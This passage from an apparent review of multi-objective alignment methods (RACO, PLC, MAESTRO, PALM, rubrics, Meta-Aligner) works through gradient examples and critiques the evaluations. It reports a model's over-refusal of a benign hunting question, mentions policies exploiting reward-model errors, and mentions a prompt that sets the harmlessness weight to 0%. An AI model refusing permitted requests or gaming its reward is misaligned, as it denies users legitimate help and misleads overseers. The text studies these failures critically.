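Even with fixed weights, a training step that helps one quality can harm another. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method meant to limit this harm. RACO calculates a separate DPO loss for each quality. Each loss has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would increase it fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way.

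A model with two parameters is enough to show one update. Suppose the gradient is $g_Q = (1, 0)$ for a summary's quality and $g_C = (-2, 1.5)$ for its conciseness, and the user weights them 0.8 and 0.2.

1. The weighted gradient is $g_0 = 0.8\,g_Q + 0.2\,g_C = (0.4, 0.3)$, which has a length of 0.5.
2. RACO looks for a corrective mixture $G_p = p_Q g_Q + p_C g_C$, with coefficients that add up to 1, by minimising $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. The constant $c$ limits the size of the correction. With $c = 0.5$, the coefficients are 0.47 for quality and 0.53 for conciseness.
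3. It then clips each coefficient so that it is no higher than the user's weight. Quality keeps 0.47, and conciseness falls to 0.20.
4. It rescales the clipped mixture to a length of $c\,\|g_0\| = 0.25$ and adds it to $g_0$, giving about $(0.45, 0.54)$. The parameters move in the opposite direction.

The table compares this update with two simpler ones. The figures are the immediate reductions in each loss per unit of step size, so a negative number means the loss increases.

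| Update | Quality | Conciseness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient alone | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| With correction, no clipping | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With correction and clipping (RACO) | 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.34 |

Without clipping, both losses improve equally, even though the user wanted quality to have four times the weight. Clipping restores much of that priority, but conciseness gets slightly worse in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives and small enough steps, the guaranteed reduction in the weighted loss per step is never smaller with clipping and is often larger.

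The RACO paper also proves that any point where RACO settles is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change to the parameters would improve every loss at once. The gradient of the weighted loss is also zero there. Training on the weighted loss alone is meant to reach the same kind of point, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO ends up with a better balance. Large models can have many such points, and only experiments can show whether RACO finds better ones.

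The main experiment is unusual in making brevity an objective. It used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators chose the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one was labelled more concise. The two labels disagreed in 60% of pairs. When quality had a weight of 0.8, RACO and two rival methods all improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's result on quality, but only RACO also improved its conciseness. Across five sets of weights, RACO had the best trade-off curve on both this model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

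These results measure how strongly the policy's probabilities favour the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. They don't show how long the policy's own summaries are. A policy can learn to assign higher probability to the shorter of two existing texts without making its own summaries much shorter.

On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two rival methods, with each method applied to four starting models. RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, and fell below half in three of the eight match-ups. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts. If so, a method no better than its rival could win between about 40% and 60% of comparisons by chance. RACO looks promising, but its advantage at equal weights is uncertain.

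Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that strict conflict avoidance is a mistake, because one quality may have to get worse temporarily before all of them can improve. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus (PLC), uses a separate advantage for each quality. If an answer is below average on one quality but its combined advantage on the others, $S$, is positive, PLC multiplies the penalty by $2\sigma(-S/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty shrinks.

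This could be dangerous when the quality that suffers is safety. Suppose an answer like the caustic-cleaner tip has an advantage of 2 for usefulness and −3 for safety, with equal weights and $\tau = 1$. An ordinary weighted sum gives −0.5, so training makes the answer less likely. PLC cuts the safety penalty to about a quarter, which raises the total to 0.64, so training makes the answer more likely. Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades as training converges, but the proof depends on several assumptions, and the policy may have learned bad behaviour by then.

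In their tests, though, PLC gave the most harmless answers. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B models with equal weights on the two qualities. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, was not used in training. GAPO also adjusts conflicting gradients. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) puts target scores in the prompt.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward only, better of two models | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
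| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

A model trained on one reward, apparently the one for helpfulness, had a higher average across the two qualities, weighted equally, than three of the four methods that used both rewards. Separate rewards therefore did not reliably produce better answers. This comparison matters more than PLC's lead, which Tan and colleagues emphasise, for anyone deciding whether to keep the qualities separate.

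### Writing the weights into the prompt

A single model can offer different balances between qualities if it takes the weights as input. Lee and colleagues put the weights in a sentence at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, their method, MAESTRO, picks weights at random, writes them into the prompt and rewards the response with the sum of its scores under those weights. The user can then change the balance by changing the sentence.

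The developer still has to decide which weights the model should practise on. In one comparison of three fixed distributions, sampling mostly near-equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution as it goes. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to 1, with one parameter $\alpha_i$ for each quality. After each batch, it updates

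$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i},$$

where $g_i$ estimates how much the policy's average score would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_i = -2$, raising $\alpha_i$ would lower the score, so MAESTRO multiplies it by about 1.22. The policy then gets more practice on the balances where it scores worst. A low score doesn't always mean that the policy needs more practice, however, since good scores may simply be harder to reach with some weights.

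Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B models and compared their trade-off curves by hypervolume, roughly the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives they measured. It needed 8.95 hours of GPU time, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separate policies.

Most of the evaluation used the same reward models as the training, which favours any method that learns to exploit their errors. To check for this, Lee and colleagues re-scored existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's scores fell sharply. This makes MAESTRO's lead more credible and is a reason for caution about other results in this area that lack such a check.

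In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds that the user should check local laws and have the right licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. The equal-weights answer seems better than the other two, and the refusal is clearly an over-refusal.

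Brevity was not one of MAESTRO's objectives, and the helpfulness reward favoured thorough, detailed answers. A developer could add a brevity reward and write "20% brief" into the prompt, but these experiments don't show how well the model would respond.

A simpler alternative is to ask an ordinary model for the desired balance, without special training. Lee and colleagues tried this with the base model, and its answers barely changed. A MAESTRO model covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on. But the base model was an early one, and current assistants are much better at following instructions such as "answer in one sentence".

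### A small set of policies

Developers may not want to trust one model to interpret percentages, or to test it at every setting. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, propose training a few policies that between them suit every set of weights almost as well as a specially trained policy would. If $J_w(\pi)$ is the weighted score of policy $\pi$, including any KL penalty, and $\mathrm{opt}_w$ is the best possible score for weights $w$, at least one policy in the set must satisfy

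$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_w - \delta$$

for every $w$. The developer chooses how strict to make $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

The PALM algorithm avoids many training runs by identifying when an existing policy must already be good enough. The drain answers illustrate this when usefulness has weight $w$, brevity has the remaining weight, and there is no KL penalty.

1. Train one policy with $w = 0$ and another with $w = 1$. The first gives the one-liner and the second gives the guide, and each scores 9.
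2. A policy's weighted score changes along a straight line as $w$ changes. The best possible score follows whichever line is highest, so it can never rise above a straight line drawn between two of its points. At $w = 0.5$ it is therefore at most 9. The existing answers score only 5.5 there, which leaves room for a better one, so PALM trains a third policy. This policy also scores 5.5.
3. At $w = 0.75$, the best possible score is now at most 7.25, halfway between 5.5 and 9. The guide already scores 7.25, so PALM doesn't need another policy. The same reasoning covers all the other weights.
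4. The third policy adds nothing, so PALM removes it.

A set containing only the guide and the one-liner then satisfies the guarantee perfectly, with both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero. The medium answer is missing from the set because the guarantee covers only people whose preferences fit a weighted sum.

In general, PALM builds a grid of weights that is finer where a weight is close to zero, down to a minimum spacing. With $d$ qualities, the number of policies it returns is at most

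$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1},$$

where smaller values of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ give a closer approximation. With two qualities and both constants at 0.1, the limit is about 280 policies, and the guarantee still allows a shortfall of up to 20% plus a fixed amount. In practice, far fewer were enough. The largest sets in the experiments contained between three and six policies, and PALM generally had a smaller worst-case shortfall than sets of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights.

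One of the four tasks used brevity and helpfulness as its two rewards. For this task, Kim and colleagues fully retrained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model six to thirteen times to get PALM's three policies. The simpler methods trained only the three policies they kept, so PALM had more candidates to choose from. Kim and colleagues also tested PALM with an evenly spaced grid in place of its own, keeping its search and selection. This version used a similar number of training runs and usually gave worse results, which suggests that PALM's grid also helps.

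The same reward functions guided the training and measured the shortfall. This is a reasonable way to test a guarantee about those functions, but it can't show that readers would find the answers suitably brief or helpful.

### Choosing the pairs and the criteria

Developers can also use several evaluators earlier, when they select training pairs. One evaluator might score helpfulness, another factuality and a third conciseness. A strict rule keeps a pair only if the same response scores higher on all three, much like the pairwise comparisons that GPDPO adds to GRPO. This removes pairs in which length or style might have hidden a factual error. Developers can then train the model on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO.

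However, such pairs contain no information about trade-offs. In the Reddit data, requiring the better summary to also be the shorter one would discard at least 60% of the pairs. The remaining pairs would teach the model to prefer summaries that are both better and shorter, but not how much quality to give up for brevity. If the developer relaxes the rule so that a large lead on helpfulness can make up for a small loss of conciseness, they must again choose how much weight to give each quality.

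Fixed weights also can't adjust the balance of qualities to suit each request, a problem that prompt-specific rubrics address. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, and a language model or a program checks a response against each one. If the user mentions dirty water running across the floor, the rubric might give three points for telling them to stop using the sink, two for putting the first step in the opening sentence, and two for staying under 60 words. If the user says the drain has blocked for the third time this month, the rubric might give most of the points for explaining the likely cause.

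Rubrics can also express conditions, which a separate grade for each quality can't. A criterion such as "if the answer recommends a caustic cleaner, it mentions gloves and ventilation" requires the warning only where it matters. This solves the earlier problem of the judge who wanted a warning in an effective answer but not in a vague one. Some criteria are also easier to check than a general grade. A program can count words exactly, while Janiak and colleagues' judge often disagreed with people about whether an answer was concise.

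A rubric's points still have to be added into one reward, so whoever writes the rubric chooses the weights. If a language model writes it, any bias the model has toward detailed answers may become a criterion. Like a length correction, a rubric can't distinguish between two users who send identical prompts.

### Who sets the balance?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, let a small neural network choose the weights after reading the prompt. Part of its training target comes from the policy's own responses. Reward models score a response on each quality, and the target weight for quality $k$ is

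$$\tilde w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{r_l/\tau}}.$$

A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives target weights of 88% and 12% when $\tau = 1$. The formula therefore treats whatever the policy did well as what the prompt called for, without requiring a user to confirm it. The weights also depend on where each scale has its zero, which preference pairs don't determine. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score would change the weights to 50% each for the same response. Xu and colleagues treat the target as a weak guide and combine it with another training signal, but neither signal measures what the user wants.

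Users would find it hard to choose good weights themselves. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness, sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and gets a model that doesn't behave as they intended. In one of their tests, equal weights and weights entirely on a single quality produced nearly identical answers to a question about killing rabbits for fun. A menu of sample answers would help, because users could choose an answer they like without knowing its weights.

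Commercial products mostly offer simpler controls. OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-5 has a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels, and ChatGPT users can save instructions that apply to every conversation. With an instruction such as "keep answers to one line unless I ask for more", a user tells the model which of several valid answers they want, information that an anonymous preference label lacks. This works even if the model learned from a single score.

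Letting users set the weights works well for brevity because the person who chooses a short answer is the one who misses the detail, and they can always ask for more. It works much less well for safety because other people can bear the risk. If the weights are set in the prompt, a user could write "Be 0% harmless, 100% helpful" before asking how to build a weapon. A developer who offers this control therefore needs to set a minimum level of safety that users can't lower.

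Many people never change a setting, so the developer still has to choose a default. With separate scores, a developer whose users complain about long answers can raise the weight on brevity or switch to another policy in the set, without collecting new preference labels. But experiments so far don't show that people prefer the resulting answers to those of a well-trained single-score model that follows instructions about length. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.
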